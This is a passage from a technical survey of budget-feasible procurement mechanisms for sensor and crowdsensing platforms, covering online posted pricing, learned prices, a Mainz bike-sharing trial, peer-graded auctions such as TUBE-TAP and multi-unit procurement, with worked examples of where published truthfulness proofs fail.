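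The calculation can fail when one device is large, because its price may exceed the remaining budget. Mechanisms for the general case therefore use linear pricing with some probability and otherwise try to hire one very valuable device.

### Learning from a sample of bids

The platform can collect bids from the early arrivals, hire none of them, and use the bids to set prices for later devices. Singer and Mittal achieved a constant ratio for additive valuations in an online market with bids. *Learning on a Budget* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Singer, 2012) did the same for monotone submodular valuations.

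*Online Budget-Feasible Mechanism Design with Predictions* gives the best ratio of this kind so far, 146, compared with 1,710 for an earlier mechanism by Amanatidis, Kleer and Schäfer. The new mechanism uses Dynkin's rule with probability 0.66. Otherwise, it collects bids from about half the devices and finds a set of them that the budget could buy, worth at least 63 percent as much as the best such set. It then sets its guess t to 29 percent of that set's value and makes linear offers to the remaining devices. Because the order is random, each half is likely to contain a good share of the optimum, unless a few devices account for most of the value.

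Only part of the loss comes from costs being private. Even when each device's true cost becomes known on arrival, the best ratio without predictions is about 54.

The platform never hires the devices in the sample, so their owners have little reason to work out an accurate cost or to answer at all.

### Learning from acceptances and refusals

With posted prices, the platform makes each arriving device a single offer that is binding if the device accepts. The platform needs no bids, but it learns only whether the device's cost is above or below the offer. *Learning on a Budget* gave a posted-price mechanism whose ratio grows with the logarithm of the number of devices. It left open whether posted prices could achieve a constant ratio, as mechanisms that use bids can.

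That mechanism fixes its guess before making any offers. *A Competitive Posted-Price Mechanism for Online Budget-Feasible Auctions* shows why the guess has to change. Suppose 1,024 equally useful devices all have the same cost, which is the whole budget with probability 1/2, half the budget with probability 1/4, a quarter with probability 1/8, and so on down to 1/1,024 of the budget. A platform that offers each device an eighth of the budget hires eight if they accept, but they accept with probability 1/8, so it hires one on average. Every other fixed price in the series gives the same average, while a platform that knew the cost would hire six on average. In general, linear pricing with a guess fixed in advance has a ratio of at least (log₂ n)/2.

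The 2025 mechanism instead tests guesses of the optimum as devices arrive. It was the first to achieve a constant ratio with posted prices for monotone submodular valuations. The platform first observes about a third of the devices to learn v*, the value of the most valuable one. The optimum must lie between v* and n·v*, so the platform considers guesses of v*, 2v*, 4v* and so on. To test a guess, it makes linear offers to a random batch of arrivals and checks whether they bring in enough value. If the guess is at most a quarter of the optimum, the batch will probably pass, so a failure suggests that the guess is too high. A pass is weaker evidence about the guess, but it always brings in value.

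A binary search over the guesses then finds a good starting point. For the remaining devices, the platform doubles its guess after each passed test and halves it after each failed one. Each test uses up devices, so if the optimum contains too few for a full search, the mechanism first narrows the range of guesses. The analysis of this procedure assumes that the optimum is at least ten million times v*, and other mechanisms cover smaller markets.

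### Repeated Descent

*Repeated Descent* (Charalampopoulos, Fotakis and Tolias, 2026) replaces the search with a simpler routine that does not estimate the optimum. The platform uses the first half of the arrivals to learn v*. It then starts with the highest possible guess, n·v*, which gives the lowest prices. After each block of devices, it halves the guess and doubles the length of the next block. Once it has collected a value of 49v* since the last reset, it resets the guess to n·v* and starts again.

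With 10,000 devices and a budget of $10,000, a descent begins as follows.

| Guess (t) | Devices in the block | Offer to a device that adds v* |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000v* | 50 | $1 |
| 5,000v* | 100 | $2 |
| 2,500v* | 200 | $4 |
| 1,250v* | 400 | $8 |

The routine stays within its budget B because it limits how many devices receive offers. If t is the lowest guess in a descent, the platform collects at most 50v* at no more than B/t per unit, so it spends at most 50v*B/t. By then it has made offers to at least 25v*n/t devices, so it spends an average of at most 2B/n per device that receives an offer, or $2 in the example. Since at most half of the n devices receive offers, the total cannot exceed B.

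The argument for the value guarantee has two cases. If the platform resets often, it has collected 49v* each time, which adds up to a good share of the optimum. If it rarely resets, the guess stays low and the offers stay generous for long stretches, during which many valuable devices arrive because the order is random. Most of their value is then either already provided by the hired set or available at prices the devices will accept.

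This routine has a ratio of 640 when the optimum is at least 8,000v*. For smaller markets, Charalampopoulos and colleagues use a mechanism with a ratio of 326, or Dynkin's rule with a ratio of 80. The platform doesn't know which case applies, so it chooses among the three at random, with probabilities of 640/1,046, 326/1,046 and 80/1,046 respectively. In every case, the option suited to the market contributes at least 1/1,046 of the optimum to the average value obtained. The overall ratio of 1,046 is at least 200 times better than that of the 2025 mechanism.

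They also obtained the first constant ratio, 181,000, for posted prices when adding a device can reduce the total value, for example through radio interference. Their mechanism builds two groups of devices, also keeps a random half of each, and chooses one of these four sets at random to use. It pays every device that accepts, including those it does not use.

### How to read such large constants

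A ratio of 1,046 guarantees less than 0.1% of the optimum. In a small market, a platform could do as well by picking one position in the queue at random, hiring the device that arrives there and paying it the whole budget. Submodularity implies that the devices' individual values add up to at least the optimum, so this rule has a ratio of at most n, the number of devices. Its guarantee is therefore better than that of the posted-price mechanism when fewer than 1,046 devices arrive, or fewer than 181,000 with interference.

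The bounds are constants, so the guarantee does not weaken as the market grows. They are poor predictors of a platform's actual results, because they are derived for a worst-case market using inequalities that may be loose. A mechanism designed to make a proof work can also be hard to use. Singla and Krause found that the recommended parameters of the posted-price mechanism from *Learning on a Budget* did not work in practice. One parameter was 4,000, which would have required an extremely large pool of workers, and they replaced it with 5.

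These constant ratios are compatible with the result, from research on deterministic clock auctions, that binding take-it-or-leave-it offers cannot guarantee a constant ratio, because that result concerns mechanisms that make no random choices. If a platform makes its offers in a fixed order without random choices, an adversary can work out who will receive each offer and set that device's cost just above a low offer, or at zero when the offer is high. Random order prevents this. A platform that has access to all its devices at once could shuffle them itself and run Repeated Descent, so the impossibility result cannot extend to mechanisms that make random choices and need a good ratio only on average.

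An XOS valuation is the highest of several additive valuations. Charalampopoulos and colleagues proved that no online mechanism has a constant ratio for this class, even when devices arrive in random order, although some offline mechanisms do. Suppose a platform can use readings from only one neighbourhood, and its value is the number of working sensors it hires there. Each neighbourhood has m sensors, the budget covers m sensors in total, and each sensor works with probability 1/m. If there are many neighbourhoods, a few will have far more working sensors than average, and a fully informed platform would hire from the best of them. An online platform learns whether a sensor works only when it arrives, so after its first hire in a neighbourhood, it can expect less than one more working sensor there.

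With suitable group sizes, the ratio grows at least as fast as log n/(log log n)². Every sensor in this example has the same cost, so bids would not help. The ratio grows because the platform does not know which sensors are still to come.

### Using a prediction

A city that buys readings every month may know roughly how much its budget can buy. *Online Budget-Feasible Mechanism Design with Predictions* gives a mechanism that takes such a prediction of the optimum as input. With probability 0.46, the platform hires the first device worth at least 37 percent of the prediction and pays it the whole budget. Otherwise, it uses linear pricing with t equal to 68.5 percent of the prediction. If the prediction is exact, the ratio is 6.

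A platform that relied entirely on a prediction could get almost nothing if the prediction were far too low. It can protect itself by tossing a coin to choose between this mechanism and the one that samples bids, which has a ratio of 146. This gives the following guarantees.

| Prediction | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Exact | about 11.5 |
| Half the true optimum | about 22 |
| Close to zero | 292 |

A platform therefore cannot get the ratios of 6 and 146 at once, because they come from opposite policies. The analysis also assumes that the prediction does not exceed the optimum. To meet this assumption, a platform needs to know a limit on how far its prediction could exceed the optimum. If the prediction could be up to twice the optimum, for example, the platform can halve it first.

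Predictions help an online platform because it lacks information about the devices that have yet to arrive. A prediction of the optimum adds little when all the devices are present from the start. Even with such a prediction, no universally truthful mechanism can beat the limit of 2 for additive valuations without losing all protection against bad predictions.

### Devices that can choose when to appear

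These truthfulness guarantees assume that a device cannot control its place in the queue. A phone passing through a junction may fit this assumption, but a monitor that is always plugged in could wait before announcing itself. Under Repeated Descent, it would never benefit from being in the first half of the queue, where the platform makes no offers. In the example, it would also do better as the 51st device to receive an offer than as the 50th, because the price doubles between them.

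A platform can remove the advantage of waiting by paying each device, when it leaves, the highest price available to it during its stay. A device that reports a later arrival or an earlier departure than its true one receives the highest of fewer prices. The platform has to reserve enough money to cover price increases during a device's stay, and the method assumes that a device cannot pretend to be present when it is absent.

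Zhao and colleagues (2014) designed one mechanism for phone users who leave as soon as they arrive (OMZ) and another for the more general case where they may stay (OMG). Both are truthful and budget-feasible, with constant competitive ratios for monotone submodular valuations. Both also satisfy consumer sovereignty, so every user has some chance of being hired if they bid low enough. This gives early arrivals a reason to take part, unlike a mechanism that uses them only as a sample.

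### Learning what devices will accept

If the devices' costs all come from one unknown distribution, the platform can learn a good price from experience. Singla and Krause designed a mechanism called BP-UCB for the case in which every worker or device is equally valuable. It aims for the best single price, p*, which maximizes

min{F(p), B/(N·p)},

where F(p) is the share of devices that would accept p and N is the number expected to arrive. The second term is the share that the budget could pay for. Suppose the budget is $60 and 200 devices will arrive. If 40 percent accept 50 cents, the platform hires 80 devices and has money left over. If 80 percent accept $1, it can afford only 60 of them. If half accept 60 cents, it hires 100 and spends exactly its budget.

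The platform doesn't know F, so it chooses from a list of prices, each a fixed percentage above the one before, and records the share of offers accepted at each price. It then replaces F(pᵢ) in the formula with the optimistic estimate

Fᵢ + √(2 ln s / nᵢ),

where Fᵢ is the share accepted so far at price pᵢ, nᵢ is the number of offers made at that price, and s is the number made at all prices. A price that the platform has rarely tried gets a large bonus, so the platform tries it again. The bonus shrinks as evidence accumulates, and the platform settles on the price that performs best.

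Singla and Krause measure performance by regret, the number of hires lost compared with offering p* from the start. They prove that regret per dollar of budget approaches zero as the budget grows, if the listed prices are close enough together. A constant competitive ratio does not ensure this, because a mechanism with such a ratio can lose the same fraction of the optimum at every budget.

Singla and Krause tested BP-UCB in simulations, without offering its prices to real workers. They used both simulated costs and bids from a Mechanical Turk survey, which asked 1,200 workers what monthly payment they would want for showing advertisements on their social-network page. Of those workers, 72 percent were willing to take part. BP-UCB obtained over 2.5 times as much value as the 2012 posted-price mechanism with evenly spread simulated costs, and over 2.8 times as much with the survey bids, even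 though Singla and Krause had tuned the older mechanism by hand to improve its results. However, every mechanism they tested did poorly when simulated workers arrived in order of increasing cost.

### A budget in instalments and a trial with bicycles

Platforms often receive their money in instalments. *Incentivizing Users for Balancing Bike Sharing Systems* (Singla, Santoni and colleagues, 2015) adapts BP-UCB to this situation. A bike-sharing company pays customers to use a different station when using the nearest one would worsen a shortage of bikes or parking spaces. The company adds money for each two-hour period and forecasts how many trips customers will make. At the start of each period, the mechanism updates B and N and carries over any unspent money. It also keeps its estimates of F, so it does not have to learn the customers' costs again.

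In simulations based on 552,030 rentals in Boston, the price settled near the optimum within one simulated day. With a daily budget of €300, the incentives improved service more than spending the same amount on extra trucks to move bikes, as long as at least 20 percent of customers took part.

Singla and colleagues then ran a 30-day trial with customers of MVGmeinRad, the bike-sharing operator in Mainz, Germany. A phone app offered customers money to pick up a bike at another station, and they accepted about 60 percent of the offers. They were less likely to accept when the walk was longer. Most participants received five or fewer payments, but a few received more than 50.

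The trial had too few participants for the mechanism to learn prices from their answers. The company instead used a price calculated from a customer survey, so the trial tested take-it-or-leave-it offers but not BP-UCB. The published results cover participation and acceptance, not whether fewer stations were empty or full.

Customers could also earn money by lying about their location, because the system pays nothing to those whose nearest station already needs the pickup or return. That rule made the budget over 50 percent more effective in the simulations. The app prevents such lies for pickups by reading the phone's location, but customers state their own destination for returns, and Singla and colleagues could only suggest inferring it from past trips.

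## An IoT platform with many tasks and devices of unknown quality

A platform can pick the most valuable devices only if it knows what each one is worth. It often doesn't know this about sensors, because a low bid may come from a badly calibrated monitor. Singh and colleagues designed a mechanism called TUBE-TAP for this problem. It serves many requesters (customers) at once, each with one task and a public budget for it. The devices judge one another's work before the platform pays anyone.

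### From declared interest to payment

Each device first tells the platform which tasks it wants and bids a price for each. A device can do only one task at a time, so two tasks that the same device wants need different time slots. The platform treats this as a graph-colouring problem. Each task is a point, and a line joins two tasks if at least one device wants both. Each colour represents a time slot, and joined tasks must have different colours.

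Singh and colleagues give an example with five tasks and 20 devices. Tasks 1 and 3 have no device in common, so they share the first slot. Every other pair of tasks has at least one device in common, so tasks 2, 4 and 5 each get their own slot. No schedule can use fewer than four slots, because device 6 wants four of the tasks.

To find a schedule with κ slots, the platform repeatedly removes a task joined to fewer than κ of the tasks still on the graph. It then puts the tasks back in reverse order, giving each the lowest-numbered slot that no neighbour occupies. A slot is always free, because a returning task has fewer than κ neighbours on the graph. But the procedure can get stuck even when a schedule exists. Suppose there are two slots and four tasks in a ring, each sharing a device with the next. The tasks could alternate between the slots, but each has two neighbours, so the platform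 can't remove any of them and the published algorithm would loop forever.

When a task's slot arrives, all the devices that want it carry out the task and submit their results. The platform draws a small batch of these devices at random and sends their work to other devices, which rank it. The device with the most first places in the batch passes, and the platform repeats this with new batches until it has covered every device. Nine devices want task 1, so the platform forms three batches of three, and the other six devices rank each batch.

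| Devices in the batch | First places | Device that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 9, 15 | 3, 1, 2 | 3 |
| 1, 4, 10 | 2, 3, 1 | 4 |
| 6, 13, 17 | 3, 1, 2 | 6 |

This screening only compares the three devices in each batch with each other. One device passes whether all three did excellent work or all three had faulty sensors, so the screening doesn't ensure the "threshold quality" that Singh and colleagues set as a goal.

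Only the devices that pass enter the auction, which uses the proportional-share rule. Task 1 has a budget of $50, and devices 4, 3 and 6 bid $10, $20 and $30. The platform hires devices 4 and 3, because $20 is no more than half the budget but $30 is more than a third of it. Each winner receives $25. If device 6 had bid $21 instead of $30, each winner would receive $21.

In the journal version of their work, Singh and colleagues also consider tasks that several devices carry out together. They acknowledge that their mechanisms for this case are not truthful. In one example, four devices share a four-hour job worth $32. One has two hours of battery life and the others have one hour each. The platform ignores bids and divides the money by Shapley values, paying $16 to the first device and $5.33 to each of the others. If one of the others could successfully claim to have two hours of battery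 life, its pay would double to $10.67.

### Votes and unpaid work

The proof that TUBE-TAP is truthful compares an honest bid with higher and lower ones. A device's bid doesn't affect whether it passes the screening, so the usual argument for the proportional-share rule still works for the devices that pass. But devices also report rankings, which the proof doesn't cover. Although a device never ranks its own batch, it does rank devices it may later compete with for the same budget.

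A single vote can decide whether a device passes. Device 3 passed with three first places, while device 15 had two. If device 4 had ranked device 15 first instead of device 3, device 15 would have passed.

A device could profit by changing its vote. Suppose the devices that pass bid $10, $14 and $16 for a budget of $50. The platform hires all three and pays each $16.67. If the cheapest device changes its vote so that a device bidding $40 passes instead of the one bidding $14, the platform hires only the $10 and $16 devices and pays them $25 each. The voter gains $8.33, and the platform gets two sets of readings instead of three for the same money. The voter needs some idea of its rivals' prices, but a truthful mechanism is supposed to make such knowledge useless.

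A more basic problem is that devices do the work before they know whether the platform will pay for it. Singh and colleagues assign zero utility to a device that is not hired. This is correct in the standard model, where such a device does nothing, but under TUBE-TAP it has already borne the cost of the work. An honest device can therefore lose money and do worse than a dishonest one.

In an example from Singh and colleagues, device 6 has a cost of $30 but bids $15, wins and receives $20. They count this as a loss of $10, compared with zero for an honest bid. But if the device does the work whether or not it wins, it loses $30 by bidding honestly and only $10 by underbidding. They also calculate how often a device can expect to win. If it has an even chance on each task, a device that carries out ten tasks can expect payment for only five.

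The formal definition of truthfulness contains a smaller error. It calculates a lying device's profit by subtracting the false bid from the payment, instead of the true cost. For example, device 4 has a cost of $10 and receives $25, so its profit is $15. If it bid $5, it would still receive $25, but its profit under this definition would be $20. TUBE-TAP would therefore fail the definition as printed. The proof uses the true cost, so the error doesn't affect it.

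Singh and colleagues also prove that TUBE-TAP hires at least half as many devices as the optimum, but this optimum includes only devices that passed the screening. For task 1, the screening removes six of the nine devices. TUBE-TAP could therefore hire at most three, even if all nine would have done good work at a cost of $5 each and the $50 budget could have covered them all.

### Many devices overbidding together

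Singh and colleagues simulated TUBE-TAP with 50 to 300 requesters and 500 to 3,000 devices, averaging the results over 50 rounds. Budgets ranged from $400 to $600. Bids were either spread evenly between $80 and $150 or normally distributed around $110. Like TUBE-TAP, the comparison rule selects the lowest bidders, but it pays each winner the next device's bid plus $10. In some runs of the comparison rule, 15, 30 or 40 percent of the devices bid 35 percent above their costs.

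Under the comparison rule, the devices' total earnings rose as more of them overbid, and Singh and colleagues concluded that the rule is not truthful. They are right, but a test in which many devices lie together cannot show it, because truthfulness concerns whether one device can gain by lying alone. Under this rule one can, since a device that bids $80 against rivals at $90 and $100 receives $100 but could bid $95 and receive $110.

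The proportional-share rule could fail the same test. Suppose the budget is $500 and ten devices each have a cost of $100. If they bid honestly, the platform hires five of them for $100 each, and nobody makes a profit. If they all bid $135, the platform hires three for $135 each, and the devices make a total profit of $105. The simulations didn't show this because no devices overbid under TUBE-TAP. They didn't test the peer grading either, since they measured only the money spent and the devices' profits.

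### Keeping graders away from their rivals

Impartial selection is the problem of choosing winners from a group whose members also vote, without letting anyone's vote affect their own chances. A simple method is to split the group at random into two halves and have each half judge the other. TUBE-TAP would also need to split each task's budget, because a device's pay depends on which of its rivals pass.

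Suppose the devices that bid $10 and $16 in the earlier example are in one half and the $14 device is in the other, with a budget of $25 for each half. The platform hires the $10 device for $16 and the $14 device for $25. If the $10 device helps the $40 device to pass instead of the $14 one, the platform hires nobody in the other half, but the $10 device still receives $16. The drawback of this protection is that the platform hires only two devices when everyone votes honestly, compared with three under the original design.

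A device that gains nothing from its vote also has no reason to vote carefully. Ranking uses battery and processing power, so the device might return a random order. Peer-grading schemes can discourage this by rewarding accuracy. For example, the platform could check some rankings against a reference instrument and pay a bonus when they agree. If it checked one ranking in five, the bonus would have to exceed $41.67, most of the $50 budget, to outweigh the $8.33 that a false vote earned under the original design. With separate halves, the expected bonus only has to make up for the small amount of battery and processing power that grading uses. Singh and colleagues cite work on incentives for honest peer grading and feedback, but TUBE-TAP neither pays its graders nor checks them.

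Rewards can also depend directly on the data. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) designs rewards that encourage agents to submit their true data, and more of it, when they all hold observations from the same unknown distribution. This model might fit monitors on the same street, but it would not fit monitors spread across a city, because the air they measure differs. A platform would still need an auction to learn the devices' costs.

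### Estimating quality from past readings

Song, Shah-Mansouri and Wong, in *Quality of Sensing Aware Budget Feasible Mechanism for Mobile Crowdsensing*, do without graders. Their mechanism, ABSee, is for a platform that buys readings from phone users repeatedly. After each auction, the platform estimates the true value for each task from the winners' readings. It then calculates each winner's mean squared deviation from these estimates and uses it to update q, a running average of that user's error. In the next auction, a set S of winners has the value

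V(S) = Σₖ μₖ ln(1 + Σₙ 1/qₙ),

where μₖ is the importance of task k and the inner sum covers the members of S who can do that task. Suppose a task has an importance of 1. A phone with an error of 0.1 is worth ln 11, or about 2.40, and a phone with an error of 0.5 is worth ln 3, or about 1.10. Together they are worth ln 13, or about 2.56, so the less accurate phone adds only 0.17 to the other.

This valuation is monotone and submodular, so the half-budget rule of Chen and colleagues would work. Song and colleagues try to use more of the budget. They replace the one half in that rule with a "crowd factor",

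θ = 1 − v*/V(S),

whenever θ is larger than 1/2. Here v* is the value of the most valuable phone. With many small winners, θ is close to 1 and the rule can use nearly the whole budget. Song and colleagues derive an approximation ratio that approaches 2e/(e − 1), or about 3.16, in a large crowd. They compare this with the 7.91 that Chen and colleagues proved, though Jalaly and Tardos later reached 2.58 for large markets.

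The value of θ depends on the winners, who depend on the bids. The platform starts with a guess for θ, then repeatedly selects the winners and recalculates θ from them until θ stops changing. The proof of truthfulness treats θ as fixed, but a phone can sometimes gain by changing θ through its bid.

Suppose the budget is $60 and five equally valuable phones do different tasks. Three phones cost $5 each, one costs $10.50 and one costs $30. The platform starts with θ = 1/2, as in Song and colleagues' worked example. To be the fourth winner, a phone must bid at most θ · 60/4.

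| Bid of the $10.50 phone | Final θ | Limit for a fourth winner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.50 (honest) | 2/3 | $10 | loses |
| $9.90 | 3/4 | $11.25 | wins and receives $11.25 |

The lower bid gets the phone selected, which raises θ and therefore the phone's own payment. The phone makes a profit of 75 cents by misreporting its cost, so ABSee as published is not truthful. The possible gain shrinks as the crowd grows, because θ is already close to 1 in a large crowd.

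The proof also covers only bids, not the data that phones submit. A phone's record depends on how closely its data agrees with the platform's estimates, so a phone could improve its record by submitting a prediction of the other phones' reports.

### Finding the truth among conflicting readings

*Incentivizing for Truth Discovery in Edge-assisted Large-scale Mobile Crowdsensing* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) estimates quality within a single auction, so it needs no past records. Users submit their data with their bids to a nearby computer, such as one at a mobile-phone base station. Processing data close to where devices collect it, instead of in a distant data centre, is called edge computing.

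The edge server uses truth discovery, a method that gives more weight to sources that agree with the consensus. It alternates between estimating each true value as a weighted average of the readings and setting each user's weight to ln(D/dᵢ). Here dᵢ is the sum of squared distances between user i's readings and the estimates, and D is the sum of dᵢ over all users.

Suppose three sensors in the same place read 20, 21 and 30 degrees. If the server starts from their average, 23.7, its next two estimates are 21.5 and 20.7, and the third sensor's weight falls almost to zero. The method works well when errors are independent and most sensors are good. But if the true temperature were 30 degrees, the same calculation would give almost no weight to the only accurate reading.

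The server uses a logarithmic valuation like the one in ABSee, with each user's weight in place of 1/q. It then runs the randomized mechanism of Chen and colleagues, which achieves at least a fifth of the optimal value on average.

As with TUBE-TAP, users do the work before they know whether they will be paid. Xu and colleagues ignore the losers' costs, arguing that the losers' data are of low quality, but a user with accurate data can also lose by bidding too high. The server also benefits from the losers' readings without paying for them, because it uses everyone's data to estimate the true values before it chooses the winners.

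Xu and colleagues tested truthfulness correctly, by changing one user's bid at a time. They picked a winner with a cost of 4.5 and a loser with a cost of 5, and neither could gain by lying. But two users are a small sample, and the test counted the loser's cost as zero.

### Mechanisms with two tiers

A platform can hire only devices whose owners know about it. *Influence before Hiring* (Bhargavi and Singh, 2023) therefore adds an earlier tier in which the platform pays some devices to notify others through their social connections. Each notifier has a private cost, and the platform tries to reach as many devices as possible within a fixed budget.

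In the next tier, the notified devices do a tiny sample of the work, and their peers grade it. The platform hires devices for the tasks only after this grading, which removes most of the unpaid work in TUBE-TAP. Each device that passes asks for a bundle of tasks and names a price for it. Bhargavi and Singh prove truthfulness for both tiers, but they prove budget feasibility only for the payments to notifiers, not for the sensing payments.

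The grading relies on single-peaked preferences, meaning that each grader has a favourite point on a scale and likes other outcomes less the farther they are from it. With such preferences, some voting rules give graders no reason to lie. Suppose five graders favour the scores 2, 5, 6, 7 and 9, and the platform takes the median, which is 6. The grader that favours 7 cannot raise the median by claiming 10, although it could raise the average that way. But a device that will compete with those it grades cares about its own pay, so its preferences may not be single-peaked.

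*A Participatory Budgeting based Truthful Budget-Limited Incentive Mechanism for Time-Constrained Tasks* (Bhargavi and Singh, 2024) uses its first tier to decide which requesters get public money. In its example, a government has $100, and five requesters need between $10 and $50 each. Ten residents rank the requesters. The money goes first to the requesters with the most first-place rankings and runs out after three. Each of the three then divides its share equally among its tasks.

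These tasks have fixed start and finish times. The platform sorts the nine funded tasks into three sequences of non-overlapping tasks, so one device could do every task in a sequence. Three is the smallest possible number of sequences because at some times of day three tasks run at once. Each task then has its own proportional-share auction. One task has a budget of $7.50 and receives bids from ten devices, the lowest being $2, $3, $3 and $3. Under the auction's rule, the platform hires two of the devices and pays each $3.

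This design, called BULINC, has no quality check. Truthfulness applies only to the devices' costs, although the residents' votes and the requesters' budget estimates also determine where the money goes. A requester therefore has a reason to ask for more than it needs. Bhargavi and Singh repeat the error in TUBE-TAP's definition of truthfulness, and their definition of budget feasibility adds up costs instead of payments. The proportional-share rule still keeps the payments within the budget.

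### Real sensors and simulated payments

Singh and colleagues, Song and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues all evaluated their auctions by simulation, with different amounts of real data.

| Study | Costs | Sensor readings | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | random | none | spends slightly more of the budget than the comparison rule |
| Song and colleagues | random | random noise levels with random errors | obtains more value than the mechanisms of Chen and colleagues |
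| Xu and colleagues | eBay bids for a handheld computer | temperatures from 1,000 taxi drivers in Rome | error below 1 percent after 40 rounds of reweighting |

*QUIDS* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent system that comes closer to a field test, though it is not an auction. Sensors in 29 taxis in a large city recorded temperature, humidity, ozone and fine particles every three seconds for two months. The platform pays drivers to take routes through areas with few readings. It estimates each sensor's reliability by truth discovery, with a correction for sensors that always read too high or too low. The corrections must add up to zero across all sensors, so the method cannot detect an error they all share.

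Drivers do not submit bids. The platform calculates each payment from a forecast of how many ride requests the driver would get on the usual route and on the new one. The payment ranges from $2 to $20 and falls if the new route offers more rides. A driver who expects the same number of rides on both routes already gets the full $20, so a driver who expects to lose many rides gets no more than that.

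Zhou and colleagues tested the dispatching and the payments only in simulation. They used the recorded routes to create 200 virtual taxis on a 15-by-8-kilometre grid, gave the platform a budget of $400, and added errors typical of cheap ozone sensors to the readings. A combined score for coverage and reliability was 38 percent higher than with no dispatching and 10 percent higher than with the best earlier methods. Errors in the resulting pollution maps fell by 39 to 74 percent.

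For these tests, Zhou and colleagues set the drivers' acceptance rate at 100 percent, far above the rate for real offers in the Mainz bicycle trial.

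## Devices that sell several units or hide more than a cost

In the standard model, each device sells one task, and only its owner knows the cost of doing it. In practice, a weather station can sell one reading or a thousand, and a company may own several stations that cost less to run together than separately. An owner can also open extra accounts, avoid competition by not telling others about the auction, or invent the data. A mechanism that rewards owners for reporting a single cost truthfully may not prevent these other forms of cheating.

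### Several readings from one device

*Truthful Multi-unit Procurements with Budgets* (Chan and Chen, 2014) studies sellers who can each supply several units at the same private cost per unit. This cost is each seller's only private information, so Myerson's theorem applies. The platform must never buy more units from a device when the device raises its bid. Each unit has its own threshold, and the device receives the sum of the thresholds for the units it sells.

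Suppose the budget is $60 and the only seller is a weather station that can supply six equally useful readings. If the platform buys as many readings as the budget covers at the station's bid, it buys at least one at any bid up to $60, at least two up to $30, at least three up to $20, and so on. A station whose cost is $10 per reading would sell all six and receive 60 + 30 + 20 + 15 + 12 + 10 = $147, almost two and a half times the budget.

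Without randomness, the platform can guarantee no more than one reading. If the station's cost is $60 per reading, the platform must spend its whole $60 budget on one reading or get nothing. A station with a cost of $10 per reading could therefore claim $60 and make a $50 profit. An honest bid must earn the station at least as much, and the platform cannot provide that profit within its budget if it buys more than one reading. The ratio is therefore six here, and n in general, where n is the total number of units for sale. This problem doesn't arise when each device has one unit, because a platform that spends its whole budget on a device then gets everything the device has to sell.

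Randomness reduces the ratio to roughly ln n, but no further. If a mechanism guarantees a ratio of f, the platform must buy at least k/f readings on average when the station bids $60/k, because the optimum is k. By the payment formula for devices that supply varying amounts, a station with a cost of $10 then receives at least $147/f on average. This stays within the $60 budget only if f is at least 2.45, which is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6. For n units, the same sum runs to 1/n and is slightly more than ln n. This limit, from Chan and Chen, holds regardless of computing time and even if the platform only has to keep to its budget on average.

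With a single station, a lottery achieves the best possible ratio. The platform draws a number j from one to six, with probability proportional to 1/j, and offers to buy j readings at $60/j each. It asks for one reading at $60 about 41 percent of the time, two at $30 each about 20 percent, and so on up to six at $10 each. It never spends more than $60, and it gets about 2.4 readings on average from a station whose cost is $10 per reading.

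Chan and Chen also designed a mechanism for many devices whose values add up, where each further unit from the same device is worth no more than the one before. It ranks all units by value per dollar and applies the proportional-share rule to them. Because this rule can lead to payments of up to 1 + ln n times the budget, the platform runs it with probability 1/(2(1 + ln n)). With probability 1/2, the platform spends the whole budget on the single most valuable unit, and otherwise it buys nothing. The approximation ratio is 4(1 + ln n). Total payments stay within the budget on average but can exceed it in any one auction.

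Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) removed this risk in *Multi-unit Budget Feasible Mechanisms for Cellular Traffic Offloading*. In their setting, a phone company pays the owners of Wi-Fi hotspots and femtocells (small base stations) to carry some of its data traffic. The value of each additional unit of capacity in a region depends on the probability that customers will need it. If a unit is worth 10 when used and demand reaches three units 40 percent of the time, the third unit is worth 4.

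Their mechanism applies the proportional-share rule to a fraction 1/(1 + ln N) of the budget, where N is the number of units for sale. If the units it buys are ranked by value, the s-th unit's threshold is at most this reduced budget divided by s, so the thresholds add up to no more than the full budget. As in Chan and Chen's mechanism, the platform sometimes buys only the most valuable unit instead.

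| Mechanism | Ratio | Ratio for 1,000 units | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and Chen | 4(1 + ln n) | 31.6 | on average |
| Wu and colleagues, randomized | 3 + 2 ln N | 16.8 | always |
| Wu and colleagues, deterministic | 2 + ln N + √(2 + 3 ln N + ln² N) | 17.3 | always |
| Lower limit | ln n | 6.9 | on average |

Ranking units in this way can fail when different devices' contributions overlap. Chan and Chen give an example in which a device lowers its bid and sells one unit instead of two. Its first unit moves to the front of the order, which changes the value of the other devices' units. A rival's two units then rank ahead of the device's second unit and use up the budget. Wu and colleagues avoid this because units from the same region are interchangeable, so a lower bid can only move a device's units forward.

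The ln n limit holds only if a device's full supply can cost more than the budget. If the platform knew that all six readings would never cost the station more than $60, it could offer $60 and buy them all. Klumper and Schäfer's mechanism for divisible work relies on such an assumption. In *Multidimensional Budget-Feasible Mechanism Design*, Neogi, Pashkovich and Swamy (2025) note that an "all-in" assumption also makes constant ratios possible when devices offer several levels of service, but they call the assumption strong.

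### Costs that depend on the bundle

Neogi and colleagues go further and let an owner have a different private cost for every combination of items it could supply. A technician might spend $10 to service any one of three monitors but only $12 to service all three, because most of the cost is the journey. The same model covers a company that owns several devices and bids openly as one seller. An owner with three items can sell seven different combinations, so it can have up to seven private costs.

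Myerson's theorem doesn't apply to this model, and no equally convenient test of truthfulness exists. A device with one item can lie only to change whether it gets the job and at what price, but a device with several items can also lie to change which of them the platform buys.

The full-information optimum is no longer a useful benchmark either. Suppose the budget is $60 and a company owns a mobile laboratory worth 1,000 to the platform, which costs $30 to run, and a sensor worth 1, which costs nothing. The company could claim that the laboratory costs more than $60 and the sensor exactly $60. The platform could then afford only the sensor, so any deterministic mechanism with a bounded ratio would have to buy it for $60. For honesty to be as profitable as this lie, the company must also make $60 when it reports its true costs. That is possible only if the platform pays $60 for the sensor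 alone, which gives it a value of 1 when the optimum is 1,001. The same argument holds however valuable the laboratory is, so no deterministic mechanism has a bounded ratio. Neogi and colleagues proved that a randomized mechanism cannot achieve a ratio better than n, the number of items.

They attribute the problem to monopolists, meaning owners who supply a large share of the optimum. Their alternative benchmark is

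max over S with c(S) ≤ B of min over i of V(S − Gᵢ),

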